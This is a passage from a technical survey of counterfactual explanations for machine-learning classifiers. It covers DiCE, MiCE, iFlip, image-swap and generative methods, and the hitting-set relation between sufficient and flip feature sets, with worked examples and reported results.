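They showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the smallest edit that would make the network predict an average result. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With unscaled squared distance, the edit lowered these to 1.5 and 38.4. With scaled absolute distance, it left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score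 to 34. Grade averages are small numbers, so unscaled distance counts even large changes to them as small. For another student, it produced an impossible average of 8.4.

Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search at first returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the result closer to the original input. Every edit for the two Black students now changed their race to white, which shows that the network's output depended on race. None of the edits for the three white students changed race, even though the network was the same, so an edit can leave a feature unchanged even when the model uses it.

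### Several different edits at once

To give people several options, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for *k* edited inputs $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i), y'\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

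The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the earlier loss. The determinant of *K* rewards edits that differ from one another. For two edits a distance *d* apart, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. This is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so the reward for distance between edits soon levels off, while the penalty for distance from the original input keeps growing.

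DiCE also replaces the squared penalty on the output with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the probability of the desired class reaches about 0.73. If the target is a probability of 1, a squared penalty stays positive after the prediction has flipped, so the search makes the edit larger than necessary. After the search, DiCE restores the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, one feature at a time, as long as the prediction stays flipped.

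Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on small networks trained on four tabular datasets about income, credit and reoffending. Nearly all its edits flipped the prediction and differed from one another, even when they requested ten per person. On the reoffending dataset, most of the ten edits from the next best method were duplicates or failed to flip the prediction. DiCE's edits also gave a fair amount of information about how the model behaves near the original input. Given that input and at most ten edits, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example imitated the model about as well as LIME, which used 5,000 samples.

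However, diversity made the edits larger. In one example, the model predicted an income of $50,000 or less for a single 22-year-old woman with a high school education. Each of her four edits changed three or four of the eight features. One edit turned her into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Such an edit is accurate about the model and may alert an auditor to bias, but it is hardly minimal and is useless as advice.

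Users of DiCE can fix some features or limit their range, and Mothilal and colleagues added a filter that removes impossible combinations, such as a higher degree at a younger age. Wachter and colleagues defend changing features independently because people also use edits to check their records for mistakes. A clerk can mistype an income without affecting the rest of the file. That defence doesn't apply when edits are used as advice, since a person who takes a degree also gets older.

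DiCE is still a standard baseline, for instance in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), but its edits aren't always valid. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), which also derives importance scores from DiCE's edits, reports that at least 96% of the edits were valid on three tabular datasets, but between 68% and 99% on hospital triage data.

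### Rewriting text

Gradient descent works poorly on text because a small change to one word's vector seldom produces another word's vector. Methods for text therefore have a language model write candidate edits and run the explained model on each. MiCE, a method by Ross and colleagues, first trains an editor from T5, a language model suited to filling gaps. MiCE hides 20% to 55% of the words in each training text, choosing those with the largest gradients in the explained model, and puts the text's label in front. T5 is trained to restore the hidden words, which teaches it which words go with which label.

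To explain a prediction, MiCE puts a different label in front of the text, hides some of the words and has the editor fill the gaps. It uses a binary search to look for a share of words to hide, between 0% and 55%, that is large enough to flip the prediction without making the edit larger than necessary. The search has four steps, and MiCE generates 15 versions of the text at each. It keeps the three versions for which the explained model gives the new label the highest probability, and edits these further in up to two more rounds. It stops once the prediction flips.

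Ross and colleagues explained models built on RoBERTa. They measured the size of an edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original.

| Task | Predictions flipped | Average size of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 33.1% |

T5 without the extra training still flipped the prediction for 99.5% of the film reviews, but it changed 36.0% of the words. A high flip rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a method finds good explanations. MiCE's edits aren't strictly minimal either, since part of an edit might have been enough to flip the prediction. Trying to undo each change separately, as DiCE does for numbers, would remove some of the unnecessary changes. MiCE is also slow, taking about 15 seconds to edit one film review.

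Polyjuice, another method from the same period, generates edits without using the model being explained, then selects those that change the model's prediction most. Madsen and colleagues consider its faithfulness questionable for this reason. The objection seems too strong for a single edit, because whether an edit flips the prediction doesn't depend on how it was generated. It is stronger against claims that an edit is the smallest one that flips the prediction, because Polyjuice doesn't search for the model's decision boundary.

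*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) replaces the trained editor with general-purpose language models. In its method, iFlip, a language model writes an edit and the explained model classifies the edited text. If the prediction hasn't flipped, the language model receives its failed attempt with feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the explained model's confidence, a list of words with high attribution scores, or a critique that the language model writes itself. The explained models were BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, so the language model wasn't explaining its own predictions.

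The next table shows how often edits by Llama 3.3 70B flipped BERT's predictions when the feedback was written critiques. The other methods also use language models.

| Task | Best of three other methods | iFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| News topics | 63.6% | 90.0% |
| SNLI, editing the first sentence | 40.2% | 56.6% |
| SNLI, editing the second sentence | 53.4% | 68.0% |

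Most of iFlip's improvement probably comes from trying again and stopping at the first success. Wang and colleagues tested this with a smaller language model, OLMo 2 7B. On news topics, iFlip flipped 74.2% of predictions with no feedback, compared with 51.0% for the best other method. Giving the model a list of important words raised this to 80.2%, but a list of random words did almost as well, at 79.4%. When the model edited the first sentence of an SNLI pair, random words did better than important ones (67.2% against 58.7%). Wang and colleagues observe that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words.

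That habit is a problem for edits that are supposed to be minimal. iFlip's evaluation measures how similar the original and edited texts are in meaning, not how many words differ. With Llama and written critiques, similarity was 0.90 for film reviews but only 0.53 for news. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because changing a news story's topic changes its meaning. But the measure can't distinguish a well-chosen replacement of a few words from a complete rewrite. In a user study, three people rated edits to ten news items and strongly preferred iFlip's, partly because the other methods' edits were often incomplete and left the prediction unchanged.

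### Swapping and generating parts of images

Changing pixels freely to raise the probability of another class seldom produces anything a person can interpret. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) therefore takes the changes from a second image that the network assigns to the other class. The network first turns each image into a grid of cells, each with a list of internal features. The method tries replacing each cell of the first image with each cell of the second, and keeps the one replacement that most raises the probability of the other class. It repeats this until the network predicts the other class.

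For MNIST digits, the grid has 16 cells, so the first step compares 256 swaps. The prediction flipped after 2.67 swaps on average. For photographs of birds, with 49 cells, it took an average of 7.4 swaps to reach a random other species and 5.3 to reach a similar one. Different second images of the same species led to the same first cell 78% of the time, compared with 42% for second images of different species. An explanation that depends on the alternative class should show this difference.

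However, Goyal and colleagues swap features inside the network, and their composite pictures only illustrate the swaps. The network's prediction flipped for a mixture of internal features that perhaps no photograph would produce, so nobody can check this kind of edit by running the network on an edited picture.

Generative methods produce a whole new image that the network can classify. Revise, which Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe and test, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code *z* and has a decoder *G* to turn codes back into images. Starting from the code of the original image, Revise takes small steps to reduce

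$$\ell\bigl(f(G(z)), y'\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_1$$

until the prediction changes. The first term is the loss for the wanted class, and the second is the total difference in pixels. Because the decoder learned from real images, its output should look like one. But a small step in the code can alter pixels everywhere, so the edit may be neither small nor confined to a few places. The search can also fail, as it did on 22% of MNIST images in an earlier test.

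Newer methods use stronger generators, such as the diffusion model in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, but better images do not solve the problem of the huskies and the snow. A generator that changes a husky into another animal may also change the background to suit it, and then we cannot tell whether the new animal or the new background flipped the prediction.

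Researchers have also used diffusion models and GANs to generate counterfactual edits for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules or maps of drug interactions. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) compares six recent systems and finds that they still trade off small edits against coverage and quality. Many earlier systems could only delete connections. Suppose a model predicts that drugs A and B are safe together, but would predict a bad reaction if drug A also interacted with drug C. Only an edit that adds a connection can show this, and it matters to a patient who already takes C. Sufficient sets can't show it either, because they contain only features that the input already has.

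### Edits and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are computed in nearly the same way as minimal counterfactual edits. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". Attacks on images usually use a different distance measure, so they tend to change many pixels by amounts too small to see, whereas an edit meant for people should change a few features noticeably. The distance measure is only a setting, though, and researchers have proposed firmer ways to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual edits.

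In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, a film review praises the acting and the characters and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the model's prediction went from positive to negative.

Madsen and colleagues distinguish adversarial from counterfactual examples by the correct label, which should stay the same in an adversarial example and change in a counterfactual one. The words of the edited review are still overwhelmingly positive, which would make the edit adversarial. But the creators of this dataset took the labels from reviewers' star ratings and counted 4 or less as negative, so by their rule the correct label has changed and the edit is counterfactual. For many decisions there is no correct label to consult, since nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserved a loan. Requiring the correct label to change would also exclude some of the most useful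 edits. Changing a law student's race should not change the right prediction of their grades, which is why those edits were evidence of bias.

Realism may also help distinguish counterfactual edits from adversarial attacks. Wachter and colleagues suggest that imperceptible attacks work because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and they consider it at least as important for an edit to be possible as for it to be close to the original. The edited review is realistic, because people sometimes write warm reviews with low ratings. But attacks on text can be realistic too. In an invented example from Madsen and colleagues, replacing "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable" in a favourable review helps to flip the prediction, and the result still reads fairly naturally. Realism therefore distinguishes edits from attacks better for images than for text.

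Ross and colleagues distinguish explanatory edits from adversarial ones by purpose. Attackers look for changes that make the model wrong, whereas an explanation can use any change that flips the prediction. They examined 902 reviews in which their method, MiCE, had changed at most 5% of the words, and found that it replaced numerical ratings far more often than their frequency would predict. The model may therefore ignore the text of a review when there is a score. But Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE could also help attackers. Since the same edit could be used to explain the model or to fool it, purpose alone can't determine which kind of edit it is.

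It is still useful to check whether each edit changes the correct label, as long as the answer isn't used to filter out edits. If the correct label changed along with the prediction, the model may be working well. If only the prediction changed, the edit has probably exposed a fault in the model.

### Ties, jumps and manipulation

There is often no single smallest edit. In the example model, either *a* or *b* can change along with *c*, and someone who sees only the edit to *a* and *c* might conclude that *b* plays no part. There can be many ties. If a prediction requires at least 10 of 20 features and all 20 are present, the smallest edits each remove 11 features, and there are 167,960 such edits.

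The usual practice is to show several edits, which helps a person find one they can act on. This is less reassuring in an audit, because whoever selects the edits can leave out the embarrassing ones. A lender could show a rejected applicant five edits that each flip the decision and omit a sixth that flips it by changing only their race.

The smallest edit can also change abruptly between similar people, even if the search is perfect. In the earlier lender example with scaled distance, two applicants might both earn £30,000 but have been in their jobs for 5.7 and 5.9 years, a difference of about ten weeks. The smallest edit for the first applicant raises income to £40,000, while the smallest edit for the second raises it to £32,000 and adds about three years in the job.

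The two edits are nevertheless almost the same size, at 1.0 and 0.975. In general, when two people want the same outcome and face the same limits, the sizes of their smallest edits can't differ by more than the distance between their inputs, because either person's input can be changed to match the other's and then edited in the same way. If a search finds a much smaller edit after a tiny change to the input, it must have missed a smaller edit for the original input.

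*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows how a dishonest developer can exploit such failures. The developer trains a network on which the search finds edits of similar size for two groups, so an auditor sees nothing unfair. But the developer knows a slight change to the input that leads the search to a much smaller edit, and can offer this route to one group only. The manipulation worked against Wachter and colleagues' method, a version of it that changes fewer features, a method guided by typical examples of the desired class, and DiCE. The experiments covered only neural networks.

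This is a serious objection to using a single search as an audit. It is not a reason to prefer additive scores, since *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) demonstrates attacks on both. A manipulated edit still flips the prediction when applied, but the claim that no smaller edit would have done so is false. An auditor can test that claim by repeating the search from slightly altered inputs.

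### How people edit

Many methods assume that people want the smallest possible change. Delaney and colleagues tested this by giving 42 students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The students edited each digit with an on-screen pen and eraser so that the network would label it correctly. Half were told to make the smallest changes they could.

The students made larger edits than three of the four methods, including Wachter and colleagues' but not Revise. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than these three methods. The students' digits were also clearer examples of the right class. The network's average confidence in the new label was 0.94 for their edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the four methods. In a pilot study with drawings, people added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had taken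 for a mushroom, while most of the methods changed a few pixels almost invisibly.

Some of this gap comes from the set-up. A pen can't make the faint changes to many pixels that an algorithm can. Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the students' versions of each digit before comparing them with the methods' results. Averaging can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual versions are on average. But it could have made the digits look more typical by smoothing out individual quirks.

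A similar difference appeared with text. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits to 76 film reviews with human edits. MiCE changed 17.9% of the words and people changed 14.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. The people were rewriting the reviews to reverse their actual sentiment, and didn't know about the model's tendency to rely on numerical ratings. In this case, agreement with the human edits would have been poor evidence that MiCE's edits were faithful to the model.

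The difference is therefore a drawback mainly when minimal edits are meant to teach someone what distinguishes two classes. A clear example of the other class may teach this better than an input that has barely crossed the boundary. The small, unexpected edit is more informative for finding out what the model responds to.

Researchers do not yet know whether either kind of edit helps people. In Goyal and colleagues' study, 26 graduate students learned to tell bird species apart. They identified 78.8% of test images correctly after seeing swapped regions, compared with 74.3% after seeing highlighted regions and 71.1% without explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Delaney and colleagues estimate that the design needed more than 100 participants. They also reviewed other user studies and found mixed results. Counterfactual explanations improved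 people's understanding of a simulated app that advised them about drinking and driving. With a simulated app for insulin doses, the explanations did not improve people's predictions, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

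## How the features that keep a prediction relate to those that flip it

Every counterfactual edit picks out a set of features, the ones it changes. Under the strictest definition of sufficiency, anyone who has all the minimal sufficient sets can work out all the minimal sets of changed features, and vice versa, without running the model again.

A set of features is a flip set if changing only those features can change the prediction. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a flip set. The example model outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 or if *c* is 1. For the input *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, its minimal flip sets are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}, and its minimal sufficient sets are {*c*} and {*a*, *b*}.

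### Blocking every flip

Suppose that "sufficient" means the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Then a set is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every flip set. The proof has two steps:

1. Let *S* be sufficient and *F* be a flip set. If they had no feature in common, someone could flip the prediction by changing *F* without touching *S*, and *S* would not be sufficient. So they share a feature.
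2. Let *S* be insufficient. Then some change to the features outside *S* flips the prediction. The features that change form a flip set, and none of them is in *S*. So *S* misses at least one flip set.

A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the flip sets, and the minimal flip sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. This second relation holds because a set that shares no feature with some sufficient set can't flip the prediction, and if a set can't flip the prediction, the features outside it are sufficient.

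In the example model, the flip sets are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}. Both contain *c*, so {*c*} is a hitting set. A hitting set without *c* needs *a* to hit the first and *b* to hit the second, which gives {*a*, *b*}. In the other direction, a set that hits both {*c*} and {*a*, *b*} must contain *c* and either *a* or *b*, which gives the two flip sets again.

The two kinds of set can coincide. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) use a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are 1. If all three are 1, each pair is both a minimal sufficient set and a minimal flip set.

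In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved the result for machine learning models by applying a theorem Raymond Reiter developed in the 1980s for diagnosing faulty systems. They then used it to list every minimal set of both kinds for boosted-tree models on six datasets. The table gives the average number of sets per input.

| Dataset | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flip sets |
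|---|---|---|
| Income | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Loans | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| COMPAS reoffending scores | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 |
| Spam | 8.1 | 10.6 |

Listing all the sets took between 0.1 and 17 seconds per input on average. Flip sets were more numerous than sufficient sets but smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the dataset, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for sufficient sets. A German credit decision typically has about 60 sufficient sets, so a single one may not be representative.

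The result also gives a way to search for the smallest sufficient set. The search keeps a list of known flip sets, picks the smallest set that hits all of them, and runs a verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the verifier returns an input that flips the prediction, and the features changed in that input form another flip set, which is added to the list. In the example model, if the list contains only {*a*, *c*}, the search might pick {*a*}. The verifier finds that setting *b* and *c* to 0 flips the output, so {*b*, *c*} joins the list. Now {*c*} is the only single-feature set that hits both, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient.

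*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that finding flip sets, and then the smallest set containing at least one feature from each (the smallest hitting set), is often faster than looking for the smallest sufficient set directly. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but solvers can often do it in practice.

Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their theorem applies only when a flip means a change to any other class, whereas many counterfactual edits aim at a particular one. In the earlier reading test, the model answered that Ann would travel "by train". If a set of words includes at least one word from every flip set that leads to "by car", fixing those words guarantees only that the answer won't become "by car", and it could still become "on foot".

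### Where masking breaks the link

With masking, *S* is sufficient if $v(S) \geq \tau$, and *F* is a flip set if masking it brings the output below τ, so that $v(N \setminus F) < \tau$. The first step of the proof can then fail. It does for the model that misled the SIS search, which outputs 1 if *a* is 1 and *b* equals *c*. With the input *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 and a mask of zeros,

$$v(\{a\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{a, c\}) = 0, \qquad v(\{a, b, c\}) = 1.$$

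Keeping only *a* preserves the prediction and masking only *b* flips it, even though {*a*} and {*b*} share no features. This can happen because the test of {*a*} masks *b* and *c* together, not either one alone.

The second step of the proof still works, so a set that shares a feature with every flip set is always sufficient. The first step works only if we assume that adding features never undoes sufficiency, that is, if $v(S) \geq \tau$ and *T* contains *S*, then $v(T) \geq \tau$. Under that assumption, if *F* and a sufficient set *S* share no features, the features that remain after masking *F* include all of *S*, so the output stays at or above τ and *F* can't be a flip set.

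Sufficiency in the any-value sense always meets this condition. The example model also meets it with a mask of zeros, since changing a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers its output. Trained networks often don't meet it, as with the handwritten 9 from the SIS experiments.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give an example from a trained network, though they don't discuss it in these terms. An LSTM classified "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Either "choose" or "even" was enough to keep the prediction when the placeholder "UNK" replaced all the other words. But in the full text, replacing any one of "better", "choose", "paul" or "even" flipped it. So "choose" was sufficient, yet replacing "even" flipped the prediction while "choose" was still present, the same failure as in the small model.

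Another of their examples fits the theorem. The network wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together enough for this prediction, and replacing any one of them flipped it. (The replacement here was "plate", because the network classified the usual placeholder as positive.)

A stricter test can restore the link for any model. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) considers requiring a set to keep the prediction whichever of the other features are masked, not just when all of them are. This is the any-value test with two possible values per feature, the original and the mask. The proof therefore applies again, as long as a set also counts as a flip set when masking only some of its features flips the prediction. The drawback is the number of checks, since 20 features outside the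 set can be masked in about a million combinations.

Probabilistic sufficiency also violates the condition, because adding a feature to an anchor can lower its precision, the probability that the prediction holds. Suppose a model outputs 0 only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the input is *a* = *b* = 1, and each unfixed feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The prediction holds with probability 3/4 when no features are fixed, 1/2 when only *a* is fixed, and 1 when both are fixed.

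*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that this problem disappears when we average over all inputs instead of explaining a single one. In the same model, the average probability rises from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 with *a* fixed, because fixing *a* raises the probability for inputs where *a* is 0 by more than it lowers it for the others. Removing features one at a time therefore always ends at a minimal set for the average. But people usually want an explanation for a single input. In that case, removing features this way may not end at a minimal set, and finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

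### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who call a feature "necessary" for a prediction may mean any of these things:

- Changing the feature alone can flip the prediction.
- Every sufficient set contains the feature.
- Removing the feature, or a set that includes it, returns the output to its baseline level.

Suppose a set of features counts as sufficient when fixing their values preserves the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, prove that changing a single feature can then flip the prediction exactly when every sufficient set contains that feature. If some sufficient set lacked the feature, all the other features together would also be sufficient, so changing this one could not flip the prediction. Conversely, if every sufficient set contains the feature, the others are not sufficient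 without it, so some new value for it must flip the prediction.

In one example, a decision tree recommends a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85. The minimal sufficient sets are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}. Duration is in both sets, so changing it alone can reverse the recommendation. Changing the rating and year can also reverse it, but only if both change.

Because of this equivalence, one can test whether a feature is necessary by running the model once for each value the feature can take, with the rest of the input unchanged. It is much harder to find out whether a feature is in any minimal sufficient set, which a lender might want to know about an applicant's race. Huang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for models in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) note in *Towards Rigorous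 Explainability by Feature Attribution* that a feature in no minimal sufficient set is in no minimal flip set either. If changing race alone flips the prediction, then race matters, but if it doesn't, race could still be in some minimal sufficient set.

Features that can each flip a prediction on their own sometimes reveal a fault in the model. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from fakes made by a GAN. For one real 6, changing any one of many pixels near the edge of the image could flip the prediction, so every sufficient set for "real" had to include all of those pixels, even though they have nothing to do with the shape of a 6. The GAN tended to leave a few grey pixels near the edge, and the model had learned to use them to detect fakes.

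Under masking, the equivalence holds in only one direction. If a feature is in every sufficient set, masking it must flip the prediction, because the remaining features aren't sufficient. But masking a feature can flip the prediction even when some sufficient set omits it, as with *b* in the model where *b* must equal *c*.

A set of features can also be called necessary if removing it returns the output to the baseline level, which is different from flipping the prediction. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 for the full input and 0.10 for the baseline, and the threshold τ is 0.5. A set whose removal lowers the output to 0.40 flips the prediction but is not necessary in this sense, because the output is still above 0.10. If the baseline output is 0.60 instead, removing a set can return the output to the baseline without flipping the prediction.

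### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

LENS, the method that Watson and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces yes-or-no answers with two probabilities. Let *D* be a distribution of altered inputs, and write $A(z) = 1$ if input *z* meets condition *A*. For a prediction *y*,

$$PS(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(z) = y \mid A(z) = 1\bigr], \qquad PN(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[A(z) = 1 \mid f(z) = y\bigr].$$

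The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often the prediction holds when the condition holds, which is the same as an anchor's precision. The probability of necessity (PN) is how often the condition holds when the prediction holds. PN differs from an anchor's coverage, which is how often the condition holds across all inputs, not just those with that prediction.

For the example model, let *D* make all eight inputs equally likely, as in the anchor search. The model outputs 1 for five of them.

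| Condition | PS | PN |
|---|---|---|
| *a* is kept | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| *c* is kept | 1 | 4/5 |
| *a* and *b* are kept | 1 | 2/5 |
| *c* is kept, or *a* and *b* are | 1 | 1 |

LENS lists every minimal condition whose PS reaches τ and reports the PN of the whole list. With τ = 0.95, the list is {*c*} and {*a*, *b*}, and its PN is 1 because every input with output 1 meets at least one of these conditions. The anchor search returned only {*c*}, whose PN is 4/5 because a fifth of the inputs with output 1 don't meet it. Lowering τ adds more conditions to the list, which tends to raise its PN but makes each condition less reliable.

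PN is a graded version of the condition that every sufficient set contains the feature. It differs from Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, which is the chance that the outcome would have been different without the cause, given that both occurred. In the example, setting *c* to 0 flips the output for 3/4 of the inputs where *c* is 1, while the PN of *c* is 4/5. For the input *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, setting *c* to 0 doesn't change the output. A high PN therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the feature would help the person who asked.

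Watson and colleagues compared LENS with anchors on 100 German credit decisions, with the threshold τ set to 0.9. The anchors fell short of τ in 14% of cases, while the conditions from LENS always reached it. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the anchors software ran with δ = 0.1, which accepts a 10% risk of failure, and because LENS checks every possible condition instead of searching. With 10 features there are 1,024 sets to check, and with 30 there are about a billion. For spam emails, Watson and colleagues kept the number down by treating parts such as the sender and the subject line as single features. They argue that a long list of complicated conditions would not help people anyway. That is probably true, but it doesn't solve the problem for images, where choosing how to group the pixels is itself difficult.

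### One set that is both

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes looking for a single set that keeps the output when it stays and returns the output to the baseline when it goes. For a set *S*, the two errors are

$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) = |v(N) - v(S)|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S) = |v(N \setminus S) - v(\emptyset)|,$$

and the search minimises a weighted average of them over sets of at most *k* features:

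$$\min_{|S| \leq k} \; \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S).$$

The weight α ranges from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency counts. If the weighted average of the two errors is ε, the sufficiency error is at most ε/α and the necessity error at most ε/(1 − α). With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.5, both are at most 0.1. With α = 0.9, the bound on the necessity error rises to 0.5, which is hardly a guarantee. The choice of α also affects which features are selected. On census income data, with at most three features allowed, the selection changed steadily as α rose.

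In the example model, {*c*} has no error in sufficiency but an error of 1 in necessity, because *a* and *b* keep the output at 1 without it. The smallest sets with no error of either kind are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}. The set {*a*, *c*} includes evidence that {*c*} leaves out, but a reader who sees only {*a*, *c*} can't tell that *c* is enough alone or that *a* needs *b*.

The paper also proves a graded version of the link between keeping and flipping. Suppose *S* and every set that contains it keep the output within ε of $v(N)$, and removing *T* brings the output within ε of $v(\emptyset)$. If ε is less than half the gap between $v(N)$ and $v(\emptyset)$, then *S* and *T* share a feature. If they didn't, the features outside *T* would include all of *S*, so the output on them would be within ε of both $v(N)$ and $v(\emptyset)$. The gap would then be at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.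 The lemma needs the condition on sets containing *S* for the same reason the masking result did.

The medical experiment used a ResNet18 network that detects bleeding in brain scans. For 20 scans that the network classified as positive, the researchers searched for sets of pixels at α = 0, 0.5 and 1, replacing removed pixels with those from the average training image. The sufficient sets highlighted one or two areas of bleeding but never all. The necessary sets included at least part of every area, and the sets for α = 0.5 were nearly identical to the necessary sets. In one scan with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set covered only the bleeding in the left lobe.

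The hitting-set result explains this pattern. If each area of bleeding is enough on its own to keep the prediction, a set of features that flips it must include part of every area. The paper concludes that sufficient sets give an incomplete picture, which is right when any one of several pieces of evidence is enough. When the prediction depends on several features together, it is the sets that flip it that give an incomplete picture. In "This movie is not bad", for example, the anchor contains both "not" and "bad", but changing either word might be enough to flip the prediction.

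"Necessary" here also means less than a doctor might assume. In the scan with bleeding in both lobes, removing the necessary set lowered the output to about 0.64, the network's output for the average image. At a threshold of 0.5, the network would still classify the scan as showing bleeding after all the bleeding was removed.

A second experiment, on photographs of smiling celebrities, used a generative model to fill in the removed pixels. The sufficient sets showed only the mouth. They weren't necessary, because the generator painted a new smile when the mouth was missing. The necessary sets also included dimples and eyes, and with these sets removed, the generator produced a smile only about half the time. The paper treats the dimples and eyes as important to the classifier, but a classifier that used only the mouth could give the same result if the generator used the eyes to fill in the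 smile, much as another generator repainted the snow around a husky.

Researchers have continued to look for feature sets that are both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* calls such a set a complete explanation if no smaller set inside it is also both. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) instead maximises the joint probability of necessity and sufficiency for pairs of regions. Reasonable scores on each property separately do not ensure a good joint score. For decision trees on a mushroom dataset, the probabilities were 0.60 for necessity and 0.49 for sufficiency, but only 0.29 for both together.

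### What a flip set leaves out

A flip set lists which features to change, and a counterfactual edit also gives their new values. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, suggest that flip sets can be viewed as providing actionable recourse, meaning steps a person could take to get a different decision. The set alone does not seem to be enough for this, because a feature can belong to it even if the only values that work are ones the person could never reach. A solver normally confirms a flip set by finding an input that flips the prediction, so some new values are usually available, but they may be far from the original ones.

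*Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that flip sets and counterfactual edits match when distance means the number of features changed. With other distances, the smallest edit can change features that are in no minimal flip set. The lender in the earlier example would approve an applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in the job for one year if income rose to £50,000, so income alone is a flip set. It is the only minimal one, because no length of time in the job is enough at £30,000. But with scaled distance, the smallest edit changes both income and time in the job.

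Grouping edits by the features they change can still make them easier to read. DiCE may return one edit that makes someone 91 and retired and another that makes them a 44-year-old teacher. LENS treats both as changes to age and occupation, and gives only the new values for that pair that are closest to the original ones. In a test on 50 people from the income dataset, LENS's edits were smaller than DiCE's for the vast majority, as expected, because DiCE is designed to return edits that differ from one another.

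The lowest-cost values also depend on whether changing one feature affects the others. In an example from Watson and colleagues, a 23-year-old man was refused credit. When each feature could change independently, one option was to be 34 and have a different savings status, at a cost of 1.84. When an assumed causal model let age influence the other features, one option was to change only his age, to 24, at a cost of 0.07. But τ was 0 in this example, so a change could be listed even if it rarely flipped the prediction.

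## What additive scores cannot tell apart

Consider two models that each take two features, *a* and *b*. One outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and the other outputs 1 if either of them is. With the input *a* = *b* = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the output of both models rises from 0 to 1, and every feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. But the sets that keep or flip the prediction swap places:

| Model | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flip sets |
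|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1/2, 1/2 | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*}, {*b*} |
| *a* or *b* | 1/2, 1/2 | {*a*}, {*b*} | {*a*, *b*} |

To change the output, a person has to change one feature in the first model and both in the second, but the scores do not show this difference.

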